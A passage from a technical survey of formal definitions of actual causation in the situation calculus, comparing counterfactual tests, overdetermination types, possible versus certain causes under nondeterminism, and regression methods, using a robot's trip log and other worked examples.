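This procedure includes no check of what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Khan and Soutchanski raise this as a shortcoming of the 2018 definition, which Soutchanski co-wrote. They cite experiments in which people's judgements about causes changed depending on what could have happened instead, even though the actual events stayed the same. If causation is tied to counterfactuals in this way, a definition that doesn't use them needs some other justification.

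Khan and Soutchanski first try a version of the but-for test. They delete an action from the log, along with every later action that is impossible without it, and check whether the outcome still occurs. On the robot's log, the test agrees with the chain. Without the move to I1, neither later move is possible, so the robot stays at I0 unharmed. Without the move to I2, it stops at I1, also unharmed. Deleting the message or the last move still leaves the robot vulnerable.

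This test fails in cases of preemption, just as the ordinary but-for test does. Suppose the driver of the hacked car never installs the patch. If we delete the key-fob attack, the second remote attack succeeds, so the outcome doesn't depend on the key-fob attack.

The test can also include actions that only protect an outcome. Khan and Soutchanski overlooked these actions when they tried to prove that every action that passes the test belongs to the chain. Suppose someone lights a candle, puts a glass shield around it and opens a window, and the draught would have put out an unshielded candle. The candle would have gone out without the shield, but the shield didn't light it. Batusov and Soutchanski call such actions maintenance causes and distinguish them from achievement causes.

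To deal with preemption, Khan and Soutchanski stop the log just before the last action in the chain and check that the outcome was still absent. Backups can't interfere with this check because they come later. The outcome must also last until the end of the log. They call a chain that meets these conditions an enduring producer, and argue that a chain is an actual cause if and only if it is an enduring producer. They also prove that this chain is always the one the 2018 definition finds.

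This reply to the objection is rather weak. The definition of a primary cause already required the outcome to be false just before the action. That is also a fact about what did happen, so checking it again doesn't tell us what would have happened otherwise.

In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) propose a test that changes the log. They replace the primary cause with a "no-op", an action that is always possible and has no effect. If another action becomes the primary cause, it was a preempted backup, and they replace it too. They repeat this until no primary cause is left, then check whether the outcome still occurs.

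Their example is a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures after 5 seconds, the cooling system fails after 15, someone measures the radiation after 20, and someone repairs the pipe after 26. The temperature rises by 35 degrees a second when only the pipe has ruptured, and by 100 once the cooling system has also failed. It passes 1,000 degrees after 22 seconds and reaches 1,400 by the time of the repair. The cooling failure is the primary cause of the temperature passing 1,000 degrees, even though the radiation measurement was the last action before that happened. If we replace the cooling failure with a no-op, the core reaches only 685 degrees by the time of the repair.

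Khan, Mehmood and Zilles prove that the outcome always disappears under this test, unless the changed log is impossible or the conditions driving the change were present from the start. They warn that this doesn't prove their definition correct. The theorem would still hold if they defined the cause as the last action in the log other than a no-op, because they could keep replacing actions until the outcome disappeared.

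The robot's log shows another weakness in the test. If we replace the move to I2 with a no-op, the changed log is impossible, because the robot is still at I1 when the log has it leaving I2. The theorem allows for this, so we can't learn from the test whether the robot would have been safe. The test also covers only primary causes, so it doesn't support counting the move to I1 as a cause.

### Deleting the start of the log

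Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, build the counterfactual into the definition itself. For them, a cause is an initial stretch of the log, which may be one action or many. They look for the shortest stretch that meets two conditions:

- If we delete the stretch and then skip any remaining action that has become impossible, the outcome does not occur.
- In the actual log, the outcome holds at the end of the stretch and from then on.

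The robot's log gives these results:

| Deleted stretch | Actions still possible | Outcome absent without the stretch? | Outcome holds from the end of the stretch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| comm | All three moves | No | No |
| comm, move to I1 | None | Yes | No |
| comm, move to I1, move to I2 | None | Yes | Yes |

The cause is therefore the first three actions together. The definition correctly excludes the last move but includes the message, which had nothing to do with the harm. Liu and Belle give an example in which their definition excludes an irrelevant action, but that action comes at the end of the log. An irrelevant action at the beginning is always included, because every stretch starts with the first action. Liu and Belle prove that the cause under their definition always contains Batusov and Soutchanski's chain, and here it contains the chain plus the message.

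Their definition also has trouble with preemption and with "either-or" outcomes. Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome is that it is holding C or D. If we delete only the first action, the robot still picks up D, so the cause has to include both actions. Liu and Belle point out that Halpern's definition treats the dry forest in the same way, making the match and the lightning a joint cause. But the forest example doesn't specify which came first, while a log records the order of actions, which makes ignoring that order harder to justify.

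The results are stranger when each way of reaching the outcome takes several steps. In another of their examples, a robot picks up C, which is fragile, and drops it. It then picks up D, cools it rapidly until it too is fragile, and drops it. The outcome is that C or D is broken. The cause is picking up C, dropping C and picking up D. Picking up D counts as part of the cause only because the robot can't cool or drop D without holding it, so deleting that action prevents D from breaking. Liu and Belle admit that this seems counterintuitive.

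The problem is worse for the car without the patch. If we delete everything up to and including the key-fob attack, the last remote attack still succeeds. The shortest stretch that works is the whole log, including the attack the driver undid, the driver's recovery of the car, and the attack that came too late.

The robot's trip doesn't have this problem, even if the environment's reaction was Vul at both risky locations. The robot couldn't have entered I2 from I1 without first entering I1, so deleting the first move also removes the backup. Liu and Belle don't claim that their account is better than the others, but they recommend it for its simplicity, since it needs no recursion. For an investigator, that simplicity hardly makes up for a cause that can include the entire log.

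### Wright's test as a set of rules

The definitions so far assume that actions occur one at a time. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) uses an action language, a set of rules that specify when each event can occur and what it changes. Several events can occur at once in this language, and some occur automatically as soon as their preconditions hold. The paper's definition of causation comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Like Beckers's twelve definitions, it is based on the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which actually held beforehand.

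Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the test with a loudspeaker factory and a medicine factory that discharge wastewater into the same lake. The plant that normally treats the medicine factory's wastewater is out of order. Either discharge alone would pollute the lake so badly that a village downstream would lose its drinking water. If both factories start production at the same time, neither passes the but-for test, but both are causes under Wright's test because each is a necessary element of its own sufficient set. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it is the only cause.

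The second result depends on Wright's requirement that the conditions come before the outcome. When the medicine factory starts, the lake is already too polluted to use. The action language also distinguishes an event's normal effects from its actual effects, which are the changes it made. Switching on a light has no actual effect if the light is already on. Similarly, if the robot had become vulnerable at I1, a second reaction of Vul at I2 would have had no actual effect.

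Applied to the robot's log, Wright's test gives the same two causes as the chain. The move to I2 with the reaction Vul was sufficient for the vulnerability, given that the robot was at I1, that I1 and I2 were connected, and that I2 was risky. Each of these was necessary for the set to be sufficient. The robot was at I1 because it had moved there from I0, so that earlier move is the second cause. The message isn't needed in either set, since both are sufficient without it.

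Wright's test, as stated, also applies to conditions that are not actions, such as the fact that I2 is risky. If a fact held from the start, Batusov and Soutchanski attribute it to an unknowable cause in the initial situation. Sarmiento and colleagues instead represent each such fact as the effect of an event before the log began, so that a search for causes can end at that event.

Cases with two sufficient causes are not all alike, and people disagree about how to classify them. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, define overdetermination by deletion. Two events overdetermine an outcome if it still occurs when we delete either one, but not when we delete both. This is broader than the usual contrast with preemption, since it includes preemption as well. They then sort the cases by what happens to the two causal paths,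 where a path is a series of events that each help to bring about the next:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | An event on one path interrupts the other | One assassin poisons a traveller's canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst |
| Late preemption | The outcome itself interrupts the other path | One of two forest fires burns down a house just before the other arrives |
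| Symmetric | Both paths finish together, in the same way | Two assassins poison one drink at the same moment |
| Trumping | Both paths finish in the same way, one earlier | Two bridges collapse, one after the other, and block the same river |
| Synchronous duplicative | Both paths finish together, in different ways | Two people close parallel switches in a circuit at the same moment |
| Asynchronous duplicative | Both paths finish in different ways, one earlier | They close the switches one after the other, before the power comes on |

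Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia intend these types to replace arguments over single examples. Someone who proposes a definition of causation could instead prove which events are causes under that definition in every case of a given type. But the same case can fall under different types depending on how the modeller describes it.

Suppose a boat has to stop because a bridge has fallen into the river, and a second bridge has fallen in further on. In a model where an obstacle ahead stops the boat, this is late preemption, because the boat never reaches the second bridge. In a model where the boat stops because the river is blocked, the case is trumping or symmetric, depending on whether the bridges fell at the same time. If the model represents the two blockages separately, the case is duplicative. Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact about the bridges and still disagree about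 whether the second collapse was a cause.

### Does an action that enables another deserve to be called a cause?

Among the causes found from the robot's log, the move to I1 is the debatable one. It did not harm the robot, which could still have gone back to I0. The move is in the causal chain only because it put the robot where the harmful move began.

Some indirect causes should be included. In another of Batusov and Soutchanski's examples, an assassin poisons a cup of coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. The victim's drinking is the primary cause of death. The poisoning is an indirect cause, since it only made the drinking deadly. If we counted only primary causes, the victim would be the sole cause of the death.

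One could distinguish the poisoning, which made the drinking effective, from the move to I1, which only made the next move possible, but this distinction often depends on how the modeller represents the facts. Khan and Lespérance's definition draws it with separate terms for whether an action can occur and whether it would produce the outcome, and a modeller can often express the same fact using either term. For example, Batusov and Soutchanski's axioms make poison a precondition of drinking the coffee, so nobody in their model can drink it unpoisoned.

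A more useful distinction is whether the later event was automatic. Sarmiento and colleagues say that a natural event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, while an agent's action also requires a decision by the agent or manipulation by someone else. Starting production at the loudspeaker factory triggers the discharge of wastewater, but after moving to I1 the robot was still free to choose what to do next. Liu and Belle similarly point out that dropping an object may depend on having picked it up, but picking it up doesn't cause the drop. In the same way, the move to I1 didn't cause the move to I2, but it may still have been a cause of the vulnerability, which is what the investigator wants to explain.

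The chain leaves out some earlier steps that affected how things went. Batusov and Soutchanski consider an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks later rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Working backwards from the arrival, they reach the condition that the train would take one track or the other. This is true whatever the engineer does, so flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

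Still, the definition sometimes counts too many events as causes. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles describe a reactor whose cooling system fails, is repaired and then fails again. By Khan and Lespérance's definition, the repair is a cause of the system being out of order at the end, because a system that has already failed can't fail again until someone repairs it. The first failure is also a cause, because it made the repair possible. But without the repair, the system would have stayed out of order after the first failure, so it is hard to see why an investigator should list the repair as a cause.

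Khan and Soutchanski present a theorem that no smaller part of one of their chains would have been enough to produce the outcome by itself. This would exclude the repair, but the reactor is a counterexample to the theorem, since the second failure would have been enough without the first failure or the repair. The property is more useful as an extra condition for the investigator to check. It excludes the first failure and the repair. It keeps the poisoning, because drinking the coffee would not have killed anyone without it, and the robot's move to I1, because a robot at I0 can't make the move from I1 to I2.

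Counting the move to I1 as a cause doesn't make the robot liable for the harm. As Sarmiento and colleagues explain, Wright divides a liability case into three inquiries: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second is purely factual. The third covers whether the robot's later decision to go on to I2 matters more than its decision to enter I1.

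## Finding the causes when the outcomes of actions were not recorded

The robot's actual log contains only its agent actions:

comm(I0), move(I0, I1), move(I1, I2), move(I2, I3)

The investigator also knows that the robot was vulnerable at the end of the trip. The procedure for complete logs doesn't apply directly, because it requires knowing when the outcome became true, and nobody recorded the reactions that would show this. But the model limits what those reactions could have been, so we can apply the procedure to each course of events the model allows and compare the results.

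### The tree of possible courses

The courses of events form a tree that starts at S0 and splits wherever the environment had more than one possible reaction. On this trip it splits at the moves to I1 and I2, which gives four courses:

| Course | Reaction at I1 | Reaction at I2 | Vulnerable at the end? | Causes of the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vul | Vul | Yes | move(I0, I1) |
| B | Vul | NotVul | Yes | move(I0, I1) |
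| C | NotVul | Vul | Yes | move(I0, I1) and move(I1, I2) |
| D | NotVul | NotVul | No | – |

In A and B, the robot became vulnerable on entering I1. It could make that move from where it started, so the chain of causes contains only one action. The second Vul reaction in A changed nothing. Course C is the complete log from the previous section, where both moves belong to the chain.

Course D fits the log but not the observed outcome. Rostamigiv and colleagues assume that someone observed the outcome, so they look for causes only in courses that end with it. If we kept D, no action could be a cause of the vulnerability in every course, because the vulnerability doesn't occur in D.

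Preconditions can also rule out courses of events. If the robot had gone back from I1 to I0 and sent a message there before setting out again, we would know that the first visit to I1 had left it unharmed.

### Possible causes and certain causes

Let α be the sequence of agent actions in the log, φ the outcome, and β an agent action that the robot performed at time t. Do_ag(α, S0, s) means that performing α from the initial situation can lead to situation s. Since a situation is a complete history, each such s is one course of events. Causes(β(e), t, φ, s) means that β, with the reaction e, is a cause of φ in s by the recursive definition for complete logs. Rostamigiv and colleagues then define two relations:

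- β is a possible cause of φ if ∃s. Do_ag(α, S0, s) ∧ φ[s] ∧ ∃e. Causes(β(e), t, φ, s).
- β is a certain cause of φ if ∀s. (Do_ag(α, S0, s) ∧ φ[s]) ⊃ ∃e. Causes(β(e), t, φ, s).

Here ∃ means "for some", ∀ means "for every", ⊃ means "if … then", and φ[s] means that φ holds in s. A possible cause is a cause in at least one course that ends with the outcome, and a certain cause is a cause in all of them.

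The definitions also require φ to be false at the start and true at the end of at least one course. Without the second requirement, every action in the log would count as a certain cause of an outcome that was impossible under the model, because a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true.

In the table, the move to I1 is a cause in A, B and C, so it is a certain cause. The move to I2 is a cause only in C, so it is a possible cause but not a certain one. The message and the last move are not causes in any course.

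The reaction e may differ between courses, as it does for the move to I1. The cause in A and B is the event of entering I1 and becoming vulnerable, while in C it is entering I1 and staying unharmed. The definition of a certain cause treats these events alike because the agent action is the same.

### What an investigator can conclude

An investigator can set aside the message and the last move. Whatever the environment did, neither contributed to the outcome.

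The move to I1 is certain to have been a cause, but it may not have gone badly. In course C it went well, and it counts as a cause only because the robot had to be at I1 before it could enter I2. An investigator can therefore conclude that the move contributed, but not that the robot became vulnerable at I1 or that anything there needs fixing. Its certainty also doesn't make it a more important cause than the move to I2, which is a cause in only one course but is the move that harmed the robot in that course.

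To find out where the harm occurred, we can replace "cause" with "primary cause" in both definitions. The move to I1 is the primary cause in A and B, and the move to I2 is the primary cause in C, so each is possibly the primary cause and neither certainly is. This narrower question seems closer to what most people would mean by asking which move went wrong, but we can't answer it from the log.

The verdict on the move to I2 gives an investigator a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't measure how strong the suspicion should be. The model so far contains no probabilities, so being one of three courses doesn't give course C a one-in-three chance of having happened.

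It can also be certain that one of several actions was a cause, even when it is uncertain which one. Suppose a robot presses two worn switches, one after the other, either of which may blow the same fuse, and someone later finds the fuse blown. If the first press blew it, the second was not a cause; otherwise, the second was the only cause. One of the presses certainly blew the fuse, but we can't tell which. The robot's trip is different only because the robot can't reach I2 without passing through I1.

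### Reasoning about all the courses at once

Listing the possible courses of events is easy when only two moves are risky, but a log of n actions with k possible reactions each can be consistent with kⁿ courses. If the reaction is a quantity, such as how far a robot overshoots a loading bay, there may be infinitely many.

The alternative is to leave the reactions as unknowns and work backwards through the log by regression. Ordinary regression handles questions such as "is the robot vulnerable?" for a specified history. In 2025, Khan and colleagues extended it to questions about possible and certain causes.

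Rostamigiv and colleagues had already shown how to restate such questions in terms of what holds after the logged actions:

- β is a certain cause of φ exactly when, after every execution of α, either φ is false or β was a cause of φ.
- β is a possible cause of φ exactly when, after some execution of α, β was a cause of φ.

The words "either φ is false" exclude course D from consideration. The statement about possible causes can omit them because nothing counts as a cause of an outcome that doesn't hold at the end.

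We can then remove "after every execution" one agent action at a time, using a method that comes from De Giacomo and Lespérance. Suppose the log begins with β and continues with the sequence γ. A condition ψ holds after every execution of the log from s exactly when:

∀e. Poss(β(e), s) ⊃ [ψ holds after every execution of γ from do(β(e), s)]

The formula for "after some execution" uses ∃e instead of ∀e and ∧ instead of ⊃. When no actions are left in the log, the remaining question is about causes in a single history, with a variable in place of each unknown reaction.

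The rule for causes is the update rule from the previous section, which an operator could use to keep a running list, but applied in reverse. Suppose a is the last action execution in the history and s is the situation just before it. Then b, at time t, is a cause of φ in do(a, s) exactly when φ holds after a and one of three cases applies:

1. b is a itself, a occurred at time t, and φ was false in s.
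2. b came before a, φ was already true in s, and b was a cause of φ in s.
3. b came before a, φ was false in s, and b was a cause in s of Poss(a) ∧ After(a, φ).

All three cases depend only on s and the effects of a, so ordinary regression can handle them. We apply the rule repeatedly until we reach S0, where nothing is a cause because nobody has acted yet.

For example, suppose we want to know whether the move to I1 is a certain cause. Let e₁ be the unknown reaction at I1 and e₂ the unknown reaction at I2.

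1. The last move can't change whether the robot is vulnerable. Only case 2 can apply, so the question stays the same with that move removed.
2. The robot is vulnerable after the move to I2 exactly when e₂ = Vul or it was vulnerable already. The condition for a certain cause can now hold in three ways. The robot may have been unharmed at I1 with e₂ = NotVul, which leaves no outcome to explain. It may have been vulnerable at I1 because of the move to I1. Or it may have been unharmed at I1 with e₂ = Vul, and the move to I1 caused the move to I2 to be possible and harmful.
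3. The robot was vulnerable at I1 exactly when e₁ = Vul. The move to I1 also put the robot at I1, where it had not been before, which made the next move possible. The three ways are therefore e₁ = e₂ = NotVul; e₁ = Vul; and e₁ = NotVul with e₂ = Vul.

Every combination of reactions satisfies one of these, so the move to I1 is a certain cause. For the move to I2, case 1 applies at the second step and requires e₁ = NotVul and e₂ = Vul. That combination can occur, so the move is a possible cause. It isn't a certain cause, because if e₁ = Vul, the robot still ends the trip vulnerable, but the move to I2 didn't cause it.

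### What justifies the rewriting, and what it costs

Rewriting a question is useful only if the answer stays the same. Reiter proved that it does for ordinary regression:

D ⊨ ψ if and only if D_S0 ∪ D_una ⊨ R[ψ]

Here ⊨ means "implies", D is the full description of the domain, and R[ψ] is the fully rewritten question. On the right, D_S0 contains only the axioms about the initial situation, and D_una contains only those guaranteeing that different action names stand for different actions. We can ignore the rest of the description when answering the rewritten question. Rostamigiv and colleagues prove that questions about possible and certain causes reduce to questions that this theorem covers. In *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) prove a theorem of the same form for an operator that handles causes directly, along with what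 an agent knows about them.

These results require the log to list every agent action in order. If an entry is missing, an investigator has to run the analysis separately for each action that could fill the gap. The log must also be a single sequence, although agents can act at the same time in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance.

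Regression avoids listing the courses, but in the worst case the number of questions still doubles with every action, because cases 2 and 3 of the rule each lead to a further question about causes. If the log is complete, we know whether φ held before the action, so only one of the two cases remains possible, but if it is incomplete, both may. The earlier translation by Rostamigiv and colleagues has a similar problem because it writes out every chain that could link an action to the outcome. They acknowledge that it generates large formulae in practice.

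Even ordinary regression can make the rewritten question exponentially long in the number of actions, as Belle notes. Hofmann describes a more favourable case, in which the effects of an action never depend on the situation where it occurs, and regression adds at most linear complexity to the question. The robot's axioms are of this kind, because a move with the reaction Vul makes the robot vulnerable whatever else is true, but the axioms for dropping a block are not, because the block breaks only if it is fragile. Hofmann's result covers only ordinary questions, such as whether the robot is vulnerable, so it doesn't stop the questions about causes from multiplying.

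A better rewriting method is unlikely to solve this. Suppose a robot sets a row of unreliable switches, each of which may end up on or off. It then presses a button that makes it vulnerable if the switch positions satisfy a certain logical formula. Finally, it enters a risky location, which could have made it vulnerable even if the button did not. Pressing the button is a possible cause exactly when some combination of switch positions satisfies the formula. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, for which no known method is fast in every case.

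Regression does let us deal with many courses together. In the worked example, e₁ = Vul covered courses A and B in one step, and it would also have covered the additional courses if the robot had gone on to other risky locations.

### Narrowing the answer by observing

More evidence can sometimes show whether a possible cause was an actual cause. Khan and colleagues model a robot that can't observe the environment's reactions but can use sensors. They represent its knowledge as the set of situations it might be in, and it knows whatever is true in all of them. After an ordinary action, each situation in the set is replaced by one successor for every possible reaction. A sensing action removes the situations that are inconsistent with the reading.

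A robot can therefore lose knowledge by acting. If it knows it is unharmed and then enters a risky location, it no longer knows this, even if no harm results. In a deterministic model, by contrast, an agent continues to know something unless its own action makes it false.

Their example uses a different map from the one in the investigation. Only I2 is risky, but the robot knows only that exactly one of I1 and I2 is risky. After its four actions, it could be in any of four situations, since either location may be the risky one and the robot may or may not have become vulnerable there. It knows that the message and the last move didn't make it vulnerable. It also knows that, if it is vulnerable, the move to I1 was a cause. It doesn't know whether the move to I2 was also a cause.

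The robot then senses that it is vulnerable, which rules out the two situations in which it is unharmed. It now knows that the move to I1 was a cause, but not whether it became vulnerable there or at I2. Next it senses that I2 is risky, so I1 must be safe. That leaves one situation, in which it passed through I1 unharmed and became vulnerable at I2, so it knows that both moves were causes. If it had sensed that I2 was safe, it would have known that the move to I2 was not a cause.

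On this map, the move to I2 was a certain cause even before the robot used its sensors. The definition covers only courses that begin in the true initial situation, where I1 is safe. Only one of these courses ends with the robot vulnerable, and in it the harm occurred at I2. A cause can therefore be certain without being known, and an investigator who is unsure of the map has to check every map that might be right.

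With the original map, where I1 and I2 are both known to be risky, neither sensor reading helps because the robot's vulnerability and the risk at I2 are already known. No reading at the end of the trip could help in this model, since A, B and C leave every fluent with the same value. In each case, the robot is at I3 and vulnerable, and the same locations are risky.

The robot would have had to check its condition at I1, before moving to I2. If the check had shown that the robot was vulnerable, the move to I2 would be a known non-cause. If it had shown that the robot was unharmed, the move would be a known cause, because the robot was vulnerable at the end of the trip. A test message couldn't have replaced this check, since the robot can't communicate from a risky location.

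Settling the question after the trip would require some trace of when the harm occurred, such as the date on a file that an attacker changed. The modeller would have to represent the trace as a fluent and give the robot or the investigator a way to read it.

A reading can reveal the causes without revealing exactly what happened. Khan and Lespérance (*Knowing Why*, 2021) prove that a yes-or-no reading is enough to identify the causes if every situation that the agent considers possible and that is consistent with the reading has the same causes as the actual situation. Their theorem is about deterministic actions, but the same reasoning applies to the check at I1. If the robot was already vulnerable there, A and B both remain possible, but they have the same cause.

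In Khan and Lespérance's own example, the uncertainty comes from the initial situation. An agent is holding a block and doesn't know whether it is fragile. It drops the block and then cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile if it wasn't already. It cools a second block, picks up the first, and drops it again. At the end, the first block is broken. If it was fragile from the start, the first drop broke it and is the only cause. Otherwise, both drops were causes, as were cooling that block and picking it up. The agent can be sure only that the first drop was a cause and that cooling the second block was not. It then senses that the first block is not made of glass, which means it wasn't fragile at the start, so the agent now knows all four causes.

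It is odd to be sure that the first drop was a cause, since it did no damage in the actual history. It counts as one only because the agent had to empty its gripper before it could pick the block up again. If the agent had held on to the block, cooled it and then dropped it, the block would have broken anyway. Similarly, the recursive definition counts the repair of the reactor's cooling system as a cause of the later failure. Finding that an action is a cause in every course doesn't remove such doubts, because we use the same definition of a cause in each course.

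Agents can also lose knowledge of causes. Khan and Lespérance prove that an agent which knows whether an action was a cause keeps this knowledge for as long as it knows that the outcome still holds. Suppose someone tries to repair the robot, and the robot can't tell whether the repair worked. It no longer knows that it is vulnerable, so it can't know what caused it to be vulnerable now. An investigator can avoid this problem by looking for the cause in the log as it stood before the repair.

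This analysis assumes that sensors are accurate and always work when used. Khan and colleagues leave mistaken beliefs for future work, but real investigations must handle them. If the robot's sensor were stuck on "unharmed", a check at I1 would lead the investigator to attribute the harm to the move to I2, even if the robot had become vulnerable at I1.

Khan and colleagues also extend regression to knowledge. A robot knows φ after an ordinary action exactly when it knew beforehand that φ would hold whatever the reaction. For a sensing action, the rule depends on whether the sensed condition ψ is true. If ψ is true, the robot must have known beforehand that φ would hold given ψ, and if ψ is false, that φ would hold given ¬ψ. A proposition in the paper states this correctly, but the definition of the regression operator uses "and" where the proposition uses "if … then", and so requires ψ to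 be both true and false. This is presumably a slip, but a program that followed the printed definition would conclude that a robot knows nothing after using a sensor.

### When observing is itself a cause

Using a sensor doesn't change the physical world in these models, but it can still be a cause. The simplest case is when the outcome is itself a piece of knowledge. If the robot knows that it is vulnerable, the primary cause of that knowledge is its use of the sensor. Whatever made the robot vulnerable is an indirect cause, because without it the sensor reading would have been different.

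Sensing can also be a cause of a physical outcome if a later action requires the knowledge gained. Khan and Lespérance describe a thief who goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having the money are going to the bank, peeking, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Peeking is a cause because the thief couldn't have made the withdrawal without knowing the PIN.

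None of the robot's actions requires knowledge, so using a sensor can't be a cause of its vulnerability. That would change if its designers required it to find out whether I2 was risky before entering. If the robot then checked, went in anyway and became vulnerable, the check would be an indirect cause of its vulnerability, even though checking was the careful thing to do.

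## Asking what would have happened otherwise: fixing the environment's choice or leaving it open

A robot with two hands lifts a glass jar from a table with its left hand and drops it. It could have used its right hand, which can also drop things. Under the but-for test, using the left hand caused the fall only if the right hand would have held the jar. We can't learn this even from a complete log, because the log records only how the environment responded to the left hand's grip.

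Liu and Belle's test deletes the grip from the log. Without the grip, the jar stays on the table, so lifting the jar was a cause of its fall. That is true, but it doesn't help the robot's designers much if the jar had to be moved anyway, because they want to compare the left hand with the right. For that comparison, an investigator can either assume that the outcome of a right-hand grip was already settled or accept that it could have gone either way.

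### Settling every outcome in advance

Finzi and Lukasiewicz (2003), in *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic*, make the first assumption. They translate Poole's independent choice logic into structural causal models, which lets them apply Halpern and Pearl's test to actions that may fail. Poole's logic describes a domain using the environment's choice sets and a list of if-then rules. Each choice set lists the possible results of one uncertain event, such as {success, failure} for a pickup at time 0, and a total choice picks exactly one element from each set. The rules determine everything else. For example, a robot is carrying an object at time T + 1 if the two were in the same place at time T, the robot tried to pick the object up then, and the pickup succeeded.

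In the translation, each choice set becomes a hidden variable whose possible values are the elements of the set. Every other statement, such as "the robot is carrying the object at time 1", becomes an ordinary true-or-false variable, and the rules for that statement become its equation. A total choice is therefore a context, and once it is specified, the equations have exactly one solution for any actions the robot might take, including those it never took.

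Finzi and Lukasiewicz can add the robot's set of executed actions to the model in two ways. They can write each action as a rule, which an intervention can override, or fix the actions permanently. Fixed actions are no longer variables in the model, so they can't be causes. An investigator who wants to know which action mattered has to write them as rules.

Finzi and Lukasiewicz's simplest example is a robot that waits at time 0 and tries to pick up an object at time 1. Under the total choice, a pickup would succeed at time 0 but fails at time 1, so the robot isn't carrying anything at time 2. They prove that waiting was an actual cause of this. If the robot had tried to pick up the object at time 0, it would have been carrying it at time 1, because the hidden variable for time 0 has the value "success". The model has no action for putting things down, so the robot would still have been carrying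 the object at time 2.

The proof depends on assigning the value "success" to a pickup that nobody attempted. If the hidden variable had been "failure" at both times, waiting would not have been a cause, but the log would have been the same. Finzi and Lukasiewicz can prove their result because they stipulate the total choice, which an investigator would have to find out.

The proof also uses Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, which lets us give other variables values they never had. The model has separate variables for waiting and for picking up, and the proof changes "pick up at time 0" from false to true. Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't allow this, so under it waiting is only part of a cause, together with not picking up, because a robot that merely fails to wait still has nothing in its gripper. The two definitions agree if the modeller uses one variable for what the robot did at time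 0, with the options in its choice set as the possible values. Changing "wait" to "pick up" is then a single intervention, and waiting passes the ordinary but-for test.

The older definition, from 2001, gives a stranger result in another example. A robot picks up one object, moves to a new position and tries to pick up a second object, which it can't do while holding the first. Under this definition, the first object's original position was a cause of the robot not carrying the second. But the rules don't place the second object anywhere, so the robot could not have picked it up in any case. The proof depends on assuming that the second object was at the new position.

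### One hidden variable or two

Finzi and Lukasiewicz give each object and each time its own choice set. If we do the same for the robot's hands, we need two hidden variables, one for whether a left-hand grip would hold the jar and one for whether a right-hand grip would. We learn from the fall that the first has the value "slips", but we learn nothing about the second, which the but-for test depends on entirely.

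A modeller who suspects that the jar caused the fall might use a single hidden variable for both hands, with the values "wet" and "dry". The jar falls if it is wet, whichever hand lifts it. Since it fell, it was wet, and the right hand would have dropped it too. Or perhaps the jar was standing at an angle that suits only one of the hands, in which case the right hand would have held it.

| Hidden variables | What the fall tells us | Would the right hand have held the jar? | Was using the left hand a but-for cause? |
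|---|---|---|---|
| One for both hands: the jar is wet or dry | The jar was wet | No | No |
| One for each hand: the grip holds or slips | The left grip slipped | Unknown | Only if the right grip would have held |
| One for both hands: the angle suits the left or the right | The angle suited the right hand | Yes | Yes |

In all three models, either hand can hold or drop the jar, and the drop rates can be the same. If each hand drops half the jars in testing, perhaps half the jars are wet, or half the grips slip, or half the jars stand at the wrong angle for the hand in use. More testing of this kind won't distinguish these explanations, since each lift uses only one hand. The investigator needs evidence about why grips fail, such as water on the broken glass.

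Finzi and Lukasiewicz handle an unknown total choice by adopting Halpern and Pearl's notion of an explanation, which is relative to a set of contexts the investigator considers possible. The outcome must occur in all of these contexts, and the explanation must be a cause of it in every context where the explanation is true. This resembles a certain cause, but an explanation must also be true in some of the contexts and false in others, so that learning it is informative. No executed action can meet this last condition, because executed actions come from the log, not the hidden variables, and so are the same in every context. This definition may suit someone who wants to learn a new fact, but it doesn't help an investigator who already has the log and wants to know which entry mattered.

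### Is there a fact about the other hand?

Someone who gives the right-hand grip a hidden value assumes there is a fact about how that grip would have gone. Delgrande and Levesque's view that nondeterminism is only ignorance supports this assumption. On their view, an agent that knew and perceived enough would know how an unseen coin had landed. They accept that quantum theory contradicts determinism, but think determinism is a very useful approximation for everyday reasoning.

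In their formalism, Alt(a₁, a₂, p, s) means that an agent that intends a₁ in situation s may unknowingly execute a₂ instead. The number p measures how surprising that would be and is not a probability. An agent that intends to flip a coin may execute either "flip heads" or "flip tails", both with p = 0, or it may fail to flip the coin, with p = 1. The agent believes whatever is least surprising until it observes something that contradicts it.

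Suppose a light is on and the agent toggles its switch twice. The agent believes the light is on again. It then sees that the light is off and concludes that one of the toggles failed, though it can't tell which. If it had thought it just possible that the light was off to begin with, another explanation would be that both toggles worked.

The same reasoning applies to the jar. The robot's left hand may have slipped on a dry jar, or the jar may have been wet when the robot took it to be dry. Each explanation requires one surprising event, but only the first leads us to expect that the right hand would have held the jar. The best reason for treating nondeterminism as ignorance is that it encourages the investigator to look further. An investigator who accepts that the grip "could have gone either way" may never check whether the jar was wet.

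However, the formalism assumes less determinism than Delgrande and Levesque do. It records what the agent intended and what it executed, and lists what might happen when an agent intends a given action. It doesn't determine what would have resulted from an action the agent never attempted. For the right hand, it gives only a default expectation that the grip would have worked.

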